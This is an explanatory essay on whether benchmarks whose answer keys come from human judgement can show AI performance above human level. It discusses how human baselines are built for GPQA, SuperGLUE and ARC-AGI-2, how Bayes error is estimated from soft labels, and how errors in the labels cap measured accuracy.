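# Whether human judgement can evaluate performance above human level

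## How machines are scored against people

Researchers usually measure an artificial-intelligence (AI) system by comparing its answers to a set of questions with answers that people have supplied. This worked while machines did worse than people, because the human answers were better and the score showed how far the machine fell short. Machines now score above people on many tests, and it is much less clear what such a score shows, or how a machine can get one when people wrote the answers.

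An example, or item, is a single question for the system, such as a photograph to classify or a sentence to complete. Its label is the answer attached to it by a person or some other source. The test set consists of items that researchers keep out of the system's training and use only for scoring, and the labels for those items are the answer key. A benchmark is a test set published with its answer key and a scoring rule so that many groups can use it.

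A system's measured accuracy is the share of items on which it agrees with the answer key. Its true accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer, whether or not anyone has recorded that answer. The two can differ when the key contains errors. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on a test under stated conditions.

### Where the correct answers come from

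What a score above the human baseline means depends on the origin of the labels, and there are four possibilities.

The labeller often judges the same input that the machine will see. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, a letter by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, describes an example in which a person marks pictures of phones as scratched or not, and a program then judges similar pictures. A second person who labels the first person's pictures will disagree with some of the labels. If they disagree on one picture in ten, the second person scores 90%, which becomes the human baseline, and a program that scores 91% has beaten it.

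But the first labeller would score 100%, because the key consists of that person's own answers. The program has only agreed with the first labeller slightly more often than the second labeller does. It may be better at seeing scratches, or it may have picked up one person's habits. In another example from Ng, everyone ignores scratches under 1 mm and counts those over 3 mm, and the disagreements all fall in between. If the labellers settle on a cut-off of 1.5 mm, the human score goes up, even though they are no better at seeing scratches. In an earlier letter, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Ng mentions speech transcripts in which one person writes "um" and another "erm". It is doubtful that a true answer exists there apart from what transcribers agree to write, so scoring "better than human" could mean little more than guessing that convention better.

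In other tests, the question writer knows something the solver does not. An examiner who spent several days working out a solution, or who built the question backwards from a known result, can mark the answers of people who have half an hour. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors used this method for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions presented in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

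A label can also come from a later outcome or an independent measurement. Ng's example is an X-ray whose label comes from a tissue biopsy. The radiologist and the program both see only the image, and their answers are scored against the biopsy. Some images may show no trace of the tumour, so even an ideal reader would make mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error, which is the lowest any predictor can reach from the given inputs. Still, if the program's answers match the biopsies more often than the radiologist's do, the program has read those images better.

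Lastly, a computer can sometimes check answers by rule, for example by running code against test cases. OpenAI scored a version of its o1 model this way on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model had ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem, as the contestants did, and finished in the 49th percentile with 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold. People can dispute which result is the fairer comparison with the contestants, even though the test results themselves are not in doubt.

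A machine scoring higher than people is puzzling only when people made the answer key by judging the same input, because the test then measures the same ability that produced the answers. Other answer keys draw on additional information, such as a worked solution, a tissue sample or a run of the code, so a machine can match them more closely than people do. These keys can also be wrong, but their errors do not come from the limits of the people who take the test.

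Many newer benchmarks mix the types. *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, OpenAI's science benchmark. For each task in the research half, OpenAI had a scientist write a 10-point marking scheme in advance. An AI model then grades the essays, and a score of at least 7 counts as correct. The scheme contains the scientist's knowledge, but deciding whether an essay has earned a given point takes judgement, which OpenAI concedes is less objective than checking a final answer.

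### GPQA, a test written by specialists

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is the best-known test that relies on the writer's knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how it was built. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions, each with four possible answers. In one, the solver has to pick the energy difference, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, at which two energy levels can be told apart. Other people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field then got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they identified as flawed in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would yield 25%.

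Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two independent specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Because questions were included only if the specialists got them right, the specialists' score on the subset would be too high to use as a baseline. In 2024 OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the questions. A year later, it quoted an expert baseline of 70%. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, gives 69.7% and credits it to the original GPQA paper, but OpenAI's recruits seem the more likely source.

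GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023. In September 2024 o1 scored 77% with one attempt per question, and OpenAI reported that it was the first model to outscore the human experts. By October 2026 the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* was 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra. That is about 191 of the 198 questions, compared with 138 for the experts. Vals AI, which also publishes a *GPQA Diamond* table, no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

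The gap is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of a score near 70% on 198 questions is about 3 points. It shows that the machine beats a specialist who has not seen the question before, but not that it beats the person who wrote the question and already had the answer. A test like this can only contain questions that somebody has solved, so even a score of 100% would not show that the machine has any knowledge new to science. OpenAI made an even narrower claim about the o1 result, saying that the model was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, and not more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

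Artificial Analysis compares its Diamond scores with human figures of 65% and 34%, which appear to come from the full set of 448 questions. This apparent mismatch hardly matters here because the machines score far above either expert figure. When the margin is a few points, the details of the human baseline can determine whether machines or people score higher.

### How a human baseline is made

Measuring a human baseline means choosing the people, items, instructions, pay and permitted aids, and deciding how to combine the answers into one score. These choices vary widely, even among tests from the same year.

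*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, took its human baseline from 24 people with research experience related to their tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours on the literature before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive capabilities, based its baseline on 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers. They received $70 for up to five hours of work and could not use search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 workers from the recruitment site Prolific, who earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per item. They could use the web and AI tools but could not rely on AI alone.

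A chart could label each of these scores "human", but the best of several attempts sets a higher bar than a typical expert would. If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least one of them will solve it 75% of the time. A baseline from people who had chatbots open also partly measures the chatbots' performance.

The most detailed critique of such comparisons, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), predates these tests. ("NLU" is natural-language understanding.) By 2023, language systems had overtaken the human baseline on 6 of the 8 popular benchmarks it compared. People ranked 8th on the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, and 30th on that of SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Declerck and colleagues examined where the human scores had come from. The table gives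 their findings for five of the SuperGLUE tasks, with the best score among the five leading systems.

| Task | Who answered | Items answered by people / full test set | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 5 crowdworkers per item, majority vote | 100 / 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | 4 native speakers, majority vote | 166 / 166 | unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
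| ReCoRD (reading with common-sense knowledge) | 2,257 crowdworkers | 10,000 / 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 5 annotators per item, majority vote | 500 / 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 4 annotators, scores averaged | 300 / 1,400 | not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |

The systems answered the whole test set in all ten tasks, but people did so in only three. This matters particularly for BoolQ, where people scored 89% on 100 questions. That score has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3.1 percentage points. The best system led by 3.4 points, so a different draw of 100 questions could easily have erased its lead. Other workers might also have scored higher.

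Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay, at $3.60 an hour, was another reason for the wide gap on ReCoRD. This is plausible but untested, because they did not rerun the task with better-paid people.

The WiC answer key follows the sense divisions of dictionaries and similar resources, which the original annotators never saw. In a small experiment on instructions, 25 attendees at a conference in Copenhagen judged six WiC items in the same way. Asked whether "fall" has the same sense in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", 17 voted no and 7 voted yes; the key's answer is yes. Six items are too few to estimate a rate, but the results suggest that people score lower on this task partly because they don't know which sense divisions the key uses.

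Some flaws in these baselines, however, raise the human score. Several baselines use a majority vote of five people, which is usually more accurate than one person working alone. For six of the tasks, including BoolQ, the organisers also admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round. "Human performance" on BoolQ is therefore the majority vote of five such workers on 3% of the questions.

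The machine's score can also be misleading. In tasks like RTE, the system has to say whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Declerck and colleagues cite work showing that on several such datasets, a program that never sees the premise still does surprisingly well, because the crowdworkers who wrote the false hypotheses tended to use telltale words such as negations. People don't get thousands of training examples from which to learn that pattern. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence either that the systems of 2023 had superhuman language understanding or that people were still better. That seems right for the benchmarks they examined, but it does not apply to GPQA Diamond, where the margin is 26 points and the baseline comes from PhDs.

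Reporting has been slow to improve. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews papers that use a related practice, hiring people to grade long texts written by machines. Of these papers, 15% omit the number of texts graded and 23% omit the number of graders. None used a power analysis to calculate beforehand how many items were needed to detect a difference of a given size.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a 28-point checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, drawing on standards that Wei and colleagues recommended for human baselines. A company gets no credit for a human baseline if its model report leaves it out, even if the benchmark's original paper includes one. The company also has to state which scores would count as evidence of a dangerous capability, and whether it set them in advance. In one hypothetical example, students without special training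 score 60%, and a model that scores below 60% counts as lacking expert-level laboratory skill.

If a safety test passes a model as harmless only when it scores below a student baseline, tired or underpaid students would lower the threshold, and fewer models would pass. On a language benchmark, a baseline that is too low can lead to a premature claim that a model is "superhuman", but in this safety test it makes the result more cautious. The dangerous mistake here is an inflated baseline, such as one from students who used a chatbot, because it could let a harmful model pass.

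### Three claims about human judgement

Better human baselines would settle many disputes about whether machines outperformed people, but not the question of whether human judgement limits the level of performance we can evaluate. People who say it does tend to conflate three claims.

One claim is that when people have labelled the test set by judging the same inputs as the machine, no score against their labels can establish that the machine's true accuracy is higher than theirs. This is because the machine loses the mark wherever it is right and the label is wrong.

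A separate claim about learning is that a system trained on people's labels cannot reach a higher true accuracy than the people who gave them. This could be false even if the claim about tests were true. A scratch detector might have become better than its labellers while each of its improvements counted as an error under the only available answer key. The reverse is also possible. A hospital that used biopsies as the answer key could easily detect a program that reads X-rays better than radiologists, even if no program trained only on radiologists' opinions could ever read them that well.

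The broadest claim is that people cannot define an achievement that is beyond them, or cannot tell when a machine has produced it. This would apply even if nobody labelled anything. GPQA is weak evidence on this point because its writers could answer their own questions. A programming contest is better evidence because a correct solution will pass its test cases even if none of the organisers could have written it, although they did have to know enough to write the test cases.

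## The Bayes error and why gains slow near human level

On tasks such as recognising pictures or speech, machine scores tend to rise quickly until they reach the human score and slowly after that. The usual explanation is that people are already close to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible from the given inputs. We would also expect roughly this pattern if human labels limit what a test can show.

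### The lowest error that any predictor can reach

Suppose a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and some photographs are so blurred that the same smudge could come from either animal. Let p be the probability that the label is "cat", given everything visible in the photograph. The best strategy is to answer "cat" whenever p is above one half and "dog" whenever it is below. A "cat" answer is then wrong with probability 1 − p and a "dog" answer with probability p, so the chance of error on a photograph is the smaller of the two numbers, min(p, 1 − p). Averaging over all the photographs gives the Bayes error:

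Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p) over the inputs

With more than two classes, the best guess is the most probable class, and the chance of error is one minus its probability.

Say the more likely animal has a probability of 0.99 in 70% of the photographs, 0.9 in another 20% and 0.6 in the last 10%. The Bayes error is then

0.70 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.007 + 0.020 + 0.040 = 0.067

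or 6.7%. More training data or a larger model cannot push the long-run error below this figure, and the blurriest tenth of the photographs accounts for 4 of the 6.7 points. A single test score can still fall below it by luck. On 100 photographs the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a program that made only four mistakes would not have done anything impossible.

The Bayes error depends on the inputs. If a better camera raises the probability of the most likely label from 0.6 to 0.9 in the worst tenth of cases, the Bayes error falls from 6.7% to 3.7%. A doctor who could see the biopsy report as well as the X-ray would make hardly any mistakes. The Bayes error is therefore "irreducible", as people often call it, only while the inputs stay the same.

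The Bayes error also depends on who or what supplies the labels, because p is the probability of a label. The value of p for the same photograph can differ depending on whether the label comes from the owner's record of which animal was photographed or from a random passer-by's opinion. When the phone labellers in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* agree on a cut-off for scratches, the Bayes error falls, even though the phones and the pictures stay the same.

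### Ambiguous items and mistaken labels

If 50 people look at a photograph of a black bird, and 30 say "raven" and 20 say "crow", the share of votes for each answer is a soft label, here 0.6 for "raven". This split can arise in two ways. The bird may be too far away for anyone to tell which it is, so the item is ambiguous. Or the picture may be sharp enough for an ornithologist to recognise a raven at once, and 20 people don't know what a raven looks like. In that case the item has a clear answer and 20 labels are mistakes.

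The formula gives 0.4 either way. But a program that always recognises the raven in the sharp picture makes no errors about the bird, even though its answer differs from a randomly chosen person's 40% of the time. A Bayes error computed from people's votes is the lowest possible error rate for predicting those votes, and it can be much higher than the lowest possible error rate for finding the true answer.

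The estimated Bayes error can also be too low. If all 50 people call the raven a crow, min(p, 1 − p) is zero and the picture adds nothing to the estimate, although every label is wrong. Agreement between labellers therefore doesn't prove that the task is easy or that the labels are right.

The highest possible score also depends on the scoring rule. If the answer key records the majority vote, the 30 people who said "raven" outvote the other 20, and the program that recognises ravens is marked correct. If the key records one person's answer, the same program is marked wrong two times in five. People who quote a "ceiling" for a data set often don't say which rule they mean.

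### Ng's account of the slowdown

Andrew Ng explains the slowdown in lectures summarised in KDnuggets' *How to Improve Machine Learning Algorithms?* (2017). A person is also a predictor, so human error cannot be lower than the Bayes error, and Ng says it is usually quite close on tasks of natural perception. A program that has caught up with people on such tasks therefore has little left to gain. It also becomes harder to improve, because its developers lose the help people had been giving them.

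*Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft textbook (Ng, 2018), describes three ways people can help developers improve a program. People can label more examples accurately. They can also explain the program's mistakes. If a speech recogniser writes that a recipe calls for a "pear of apples", a developer can ask how a listener knows that the word is "pair" and change the program accordingly. Finally, the human error rate gives developers a target. If a program gets 10% of items wrong and a person gets 2% wrong, the Bayes error is at most 2%, so at least 8 percentage points of the program's error are avoidable. The team then knows it is worth trying to fit the training data better, for instance with a larger model.

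All of this depends on which people set the standard. In Ng's example of diagnosis from X-rays, a person with only basic training has an error rate of 15%, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image 2%. Ng would use 2% as the human level, because the team's result proves that the Bayes error is no higher. The choice hardly matters for a program with a 40% error rate, but it matters a great deal at 10%, where the program matches the junior doctor yet is still at least 8 points above the Bayes error. A junior doctor can label most of the images and pass the hard ones to the team.

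This notion of human level differs from the baselines in the previous section, which were mostly meant to show how a typical person or expert performs. A program with 4% errors would beat Ng's experienced doctor and might well be advertised as superhuman. It would still make twice as many errors as the team, whose judgements could help improve it.

The claim that people cannot beat the Bayes error follows from the definition only if the people and the program also have the same inputs. A doctor who has examined the patient can do better than the best possible reader who has only the X-ray. The labels must also be new to the person, and they are not new to the phone labeller who wrote the answer key.

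Ng makes an exception for parts of a task where people still do better. Suppose a speech recogniser has an overall error rate of 8%, compared with 10% for people, and does better than they do on noisy recordings but worse on very rapid speech. Developers can still collect human transcripts of the rapid speech, study how listeners understood it and use their error rate as a target. If half of the clips are noisy and half are rapid, people might have an error rate of 16% on the noisy clips and 4% on the rapid ones, while the program has 8% on both. People could then help the program halve its errors on the rapid clips, even though its average is already better than theirs. Human help therefore runs out gradually, as examples that people get right and the program gets wrong become harder to find.

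The account gives two explanations for the slowdown. If the program is close to the Bayes error, only better inputs or more consistent labels will improve it much. If its developers have merely run out of human help, there may be plenty of room left to improve, and progress should pick up once they find another way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ng claims only that progress is "usually slower" above human level, which is compatible with either explanation.

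### Does progress slow because machines pass people?

Ng assumes that people are close to the Bayes error in perception, but not in every task. Few people can guess which book a stranger will buy or which applicant will repay a loan, and Ng lists both among the tasks that computers already do better than most people. Suppose loan officers misjudge 30% of applicants, while the best possible predictions from the same forms would be wrong for 15%. A program with a 28% error rate is already more accurate than the officers and could still improve by 13 points.

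Labels for such tasks come from events. A bookshop records what its customers buy, and a bank knows who has repaid, so neither needs a person who can outperform the program. The other two kinds of help are missing, as Ng says, because hardly anyone can explain why a share-price forecast went wrong and nobody knows how good a book recommender could become. But they were missing from the start. Their absence may slow the whole project, but it is no reason to expect progress to slow when the program passes the human score.

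Another explanation for the flattening is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so cutting errors by the same factor adds fewer points each time. If a program starts with 20% errors and halves them every year, its accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, and its yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 1.25. If people happen to score 95%, the curve flattens around human level by coincidence. Human scores on perception tasks are often in the nineties, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from Ng's.

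Plotting the error on a logarithmic scale would help if the Bayes error were zero. If it is 4%, a program that halves the gap between its error rate and the Bayes error every year goes from 20% errors to 12%, 8%, 6% and 5%, and the curve flattens even on a logarithmic scale. Distinguishing a real slowdown from an effect of the scale requires knowing roughly what the Bayes error is.

A cleaner test needs a human score far below 100% and an answer key that does not come from the test-takers' judgement. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzle's author knows the rule, so the answer does not depend on majority opinion.

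Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, reported an average human score of 60% at launch. For the final set of tasks, Chollet and colleagues give a success rate of 66% of attempted test grids, or 75% when aggregated by task. They counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after a brief look counted as a failure. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, the testers were not a representative sample. The 60% figure is rough, but the argument here only requires it to be well below 100%.

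On 14 May 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as noise. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the 1,455 teams in that year's public competition reached 24%. The top score was about 54% at the start of 2026 and had passed 90% by July. These results come from different hidden sets and computing budgets, so they do not form one smooth curve. They could hide a pause of a few weeks, but not a long stall around 60%. The best scores on GPQA Diamond also kept climbing after they had passed the expert baseline.

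The ARC-AGI-2 results are consistent with Ng's claim, however. Chollet and colleagues dropped puzzles that fewer than two people could solve, so every task in the final evaluation sets contains enough information to find the answer, and the Bayes error must be close to zero. By the rule that Ng applies to the doctors, the human level is what the best people can do together. Here that is nearly 100%, so a program at 60% is still in the range where he expects rapid progress. The scores do refute the looser and more popular idea that machines slow down when they reach the level of the average person.

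With the puzzles, a program can also check a guessed rule without help from people, by trying it on the example pairs and discarding it if it produces the wrong grid. GPQA Diamond has no such check, but its answer key contains the question writers' knowledge. So we can't learn from either test what happens when the only answers available are the opinions of people who looked at the same input. In that case it matters where the floor is, and researchers have tried to measure it.

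### Attempts to measure the Bayes error

Nobody knows p, so the Bayes error has to be estimated. The older approach is to train a classifier or compare similar items, and infer from the results how much the classes overlap. This takes a lot of data when the inputs are as complicated as photographs. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler method for tasks with two classes, which is to average the smaller of the two probabilities in each item's soft label. The method needs neither a classifier nor the photographs themselves. If the soft labels are exact, an estimate from 10,000 items will be within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

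In practice the soft labels are shares of votes, and too few votes bias the estimated floor downward because they make people look more unanimous than they are. Suppose the whole population is evenly split on an item, so that its true contribution is 0.5. If three people vote, there is a one in four chance that they all agree and the item contributes nothing. Otherwise the vote is two to one and the item contributes one third. The average contribution is therefore 0.25, half the correct value. With 50 people the average rises to about 0.44, and with a single annotator it is always zero.

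Ishida and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images of animals and vehicles. Another group had asked about 50 people to label each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, creating a data set called CIFAR-10H. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts, and compared the estimated floor with the errors of several programs. The best program, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error than the floor in all four versions, which should be impossible if the floor is the true Bayes error.

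They first suspected that the program had in some way adapted to the test images. When they repeated the comparison after removing near-copies of training images from the test set, the error rose slightly, and on newly collected images it rose a lot. So the program had probably adapted somewhat, but its error stayed below the floor even on the new images.

The labels were the better explanation. The makers of CIFAR-10 had searched the web for terms such as "frog", shrunk the pictures, and then asked people to remove the wrong ones. The original labels therefore go back to the full-size pictures. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions, and they hesitated and disagreed more. The estimated floor came from their labels, while the program's error was measured against the original ones.

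To make the program's error comparable with the estimated Bayes error, Ishida and colleagues drew a new label for each test image at random from the annotators' votes, and repeated this 20 times. If 80% of the annotators chose one class, even a perfect program would get that image wrong 20% of the time. With these labels, the Vision Transformer's error was equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. They concluded that the program had reached the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H, or was about to.

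Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, quote an error of 0.05% for the Vision Transformer against the original labels, or about 5 images in 10,000. The program saw the same tiny images as the annotators and matched the original labels almost every time, so the images must contain enough detail to tell the two classes apart, and some of the annotators' disagreement must have come from the limits of their eyesight or patience. The program seems to have been better than the annotators, though the signs of adaptation to the test set make it uncertain how much better. This advantage disappeared when the program was scored against the annotators' votes, because when a test's answers are drawn from those votes, no program can beat the floor except by luck.

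The result was less dramatic for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. Ishida and colleagues gathered new votes and estimated a minimum error rate of 3.48%. A standard network had an error rate of 3.85% against labels drawn from the votes. On these figures, about nine tenths of its error was unavoidable, and a better network could lower the error rate by at most 0.37 percentage points.

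Ushio and colleagues later dealt with two weaknesses of the method, one of which was the bias from small numbers of votes. For CIFAR-10, with 50 votes per image, the original analysis guaranteed only that the bias was below 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error for two classes never exceeds 0.5. They calculated that the bias is at most 0.00276, or about a quarter of a percentage point. It shrinks fastest with more votes when most items are clear-cut, as they are in many real data sets.

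The other weakness was the mismatch that had produced the impossible result. The proposed remedy is to correct the votes using the original labels, which is called calibration. Soft labels are calibrated if 70% of the items with a soft label of 0.7 really belong to the class, and likewise for every other value. But calibrated labels can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose half of the pictures show cats, half show dogs, and all are clear. If every picture gets a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, since half of the pictures show cats, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% when the real one is zero.

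Ushio and colleagues therefore use isotonic calibration, which keeps the items in order. They sort the items by their soft labels, then find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and stays as close as possible to the items' original labels of 0 or 1. If six sorted items have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the 1 and the 0 in the middle are out of order, and the method replaces both with 0.5. The estimate is then (0.5 + 0.5) / 6, or about 17%. As the number of items grows, the estimate converges on the Bayes error, provided that the votes rank the items correctly, even if the vote shares are too close to 50% or too far from it.

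On CIFAR-10, the correction lowered the estimated floor to a far more plausible level, though its accuracy is hard to judge because nobody knows the true value. On Fashion-MNIST, another calibration method, which sorts the items into 25 groups, gave a floor well above the error a network had achieved. Ushio and colleagues tested the methods indirectly by deliberately corrupting labels. If the Bayes error is 2% and a random tenth of the labels are flipped, it rises to 11.6%, and a good estimate should rise with it. Isotonic calibration was among the best in this test on most of the data sets, but the test measures only whether an estimate changes by the right amount.

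The ranking condition also fails if most people confidently call a raven a crow, because the picture then ranks among those most likely to show crows. The correction needs a label from a better source for each item. If such labels exist, the votes are convenient but not necessary. Without the labels, the method cannot separate ambiguous pictures from ones that people find difficult.

Peer review is a case of this kind. Both groups applied their methods to the International Conference on Learning Representations, treating reviewers' scores as soft labels and the final accept-or-reject decision as the label. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for 2017 to 2023. This figure measures how hard it is to predict the decision from the scores. Ushio and colleagues describe such a figure as the probability that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad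 one, which goes too far because the data don't record which papers were good.

The estimates become even less certain when there are few votes. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied GoEmotions, a collection of short texts that people labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each text has only 3.41 annotators on average. Inoshita estimated the unavoidable share of a classifier's error in several ways, using some of each text's annotators to estimate the error floor and the others to score the classifier. This separation matters because a floor estimated from the same votes used for scoring would also fit the random noise in those votes.

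Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. For the lowest estimate, Inoshita subtracted the annotators' estimated random errors and used the remaining vote shares uncorrected, and both choices lower the floor. Methods that correct for the small number of votes gave shares between 0.90 and 1.03. A share above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the floor is wrong or that test labels have leaked, not as a sign of superhuman performance. Under all the settings, at least about 33% of this classifier's error was unavoidable, but no stronger claim held throughout. Depending on the method, the classifier either had no room left to improve or could still remove more than half of its errors.

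Inoshita's attempt to remove random errors can help distinguish ambiguous items from mistaken labels. Inoshita assumes that each annotator usually gives a real reading of the text but sometimes answers at random, and estimates how often from the pattern of disagreements. The estimated rate of random answers averaged 26% in a data set on irony and 15% in one on offensive language. Before the correction, irony looked more ambiguous than offensive language. Afterwards, the lowest estimates of the error floor were almost the same, at 13.9% and 13.7%, so carelessness may explain much of irony's apparent ambiguity. However, the model can detect only carelessness, so if most annotators miss the same joke, the model treats their agreement as a real reading.

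Inoshita limits the result to a particular group of annotators, their instructions, the text they saw and the list of emotions they could choose from. The minimum error would be different for a program that also had audio of the writer's voice. It would also be different if the program had to name what the writer felt rather than what three readers thought, but scoring that program would require asking the writer.

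## How errors in human labels limit measured accuracy

The Bayes error matters on items that are hard to judge, but a wrong label in the answer key lowers the score of a system that answers correctly, even when the item is clear. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a system that never makes a mistake scores 95%.

### What a good system scores against a flawed key

Take a test with two possible answers per item. Let h be the probability that the key is right about an item, and let m be the system's true accuracy. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to slip on an item that the key has wrong than on any other. The system gets the mark when it and the key are both right, which has probability hm. It also gets the mark when both are wrong, because with only two answers the wrong ones must match, and this has probability (1 − h)(1 − m). Together:

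measured accuracy = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m) = (1 − h) + m(2h − 1)

For a key that is right 95% of the time, this comes to 0.05 + 0.9m.

| True accuracy of the system | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 0.97 | 0.923 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 |
| 1.00 | 0.950 |

No system in the table scores above 95%, but more accurate systems still score higher. The top row also describes a person who is as accurate as whoever wrote the key. That person scores 90.5%, and a system with 99% true accuracy scores 3.6 points higher. A score against human labels can therefore show that a machine is more accurate than the labellers, provided that the errors are independent, the people taking the test are as accurate as the people who wrote the key, and the machine reliably outscores the test takers.

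Label errors make the difference harder to see. If 75% of the labels are correct (h = 0.75), measured accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5m, where m is true accuracy, so a system that improves from 90% to 100% true accuracy gains only 5 points on the test. With many possible answers instead of two, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label and measured accuracy is close to hm, but a perfect system still scores h.

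### How a worse system can outrank a perfect one

A system's errors are often not independent of the errors in the answer key, because the people who label the test set usually label the training set too, and a system can learn their mistakes. Suppose the key is 95% correct, and a system repeats every error in it but gets everything else right. That system's true accuracy is 95%, but it scores 100%, while a perfect system scores 95%. A third system that repeats half of the key's errors and gets everything else right has a true accuracy of 97.5% and the same score, so the test ranks the three systems in reverse order of true accuracy.

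If a score is higher than h, the share of labels that are correct, some of the answers marked correct must match wrong labels. A score above h is therefore a reason for suspicion, provided h is roughly known.

Without assumptions about the errors, a score of 95% against an answer key that is 95% correct is consistent with any true accuracy from 90% to 100%. True accuracy is 90% if the system repeats all the key's mistakes and adds as many of its own. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats agreement with pooled human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy, which can hold only under assumptions that rule out such copying.

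### Agreement between annotators is not the cap

Researchers seldom know h, but they can easily measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people labeling the same item give the same answer. Many have taken this rate as the highest score a machine could get, reasoning that if people agree with each other only 82% of the time, a machine can't agree with them more often than that.

A perfect system can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. On a task with two possible labels, two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect system agrees with either of them on 90%, because only one person's mistakes reduce the agreement.

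In 2017 Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the idea that agreement between human labellers limits machine performance. They found six papers that stated it, some by leading researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service found no source either. Some of the statements are about the accuracy of any classifier, while Resnik and Lin wrote only that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Their version is closer to the truth, although the accuracy of the labels, rather than agreement between the labellers, is what limits measurement.

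Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 language systems, from six papers, that had scored above the agreement between annotators. Their median score was 0.836, compared with a median agreement of 0.75. Because Boguslav and Cohen had searched for such systems, we can't estimate from these 20 how common they are.

Some of the comparisons also used different measures for systems and annotators. The usual score for systems was F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of all positives that it finds. The usual measure of agreement between annotators was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If half of the items are positive, two annotators who agree on 82% of them have a kappa of (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.64. A system with an F1 of 0.70 would then appear to have beaten the annotators, even though it agreed with them less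 often than they agreed with each other. The two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark the names of diseases in a long text, but not in a task like deciding whether a witness is lying, which was among the 20 cases.

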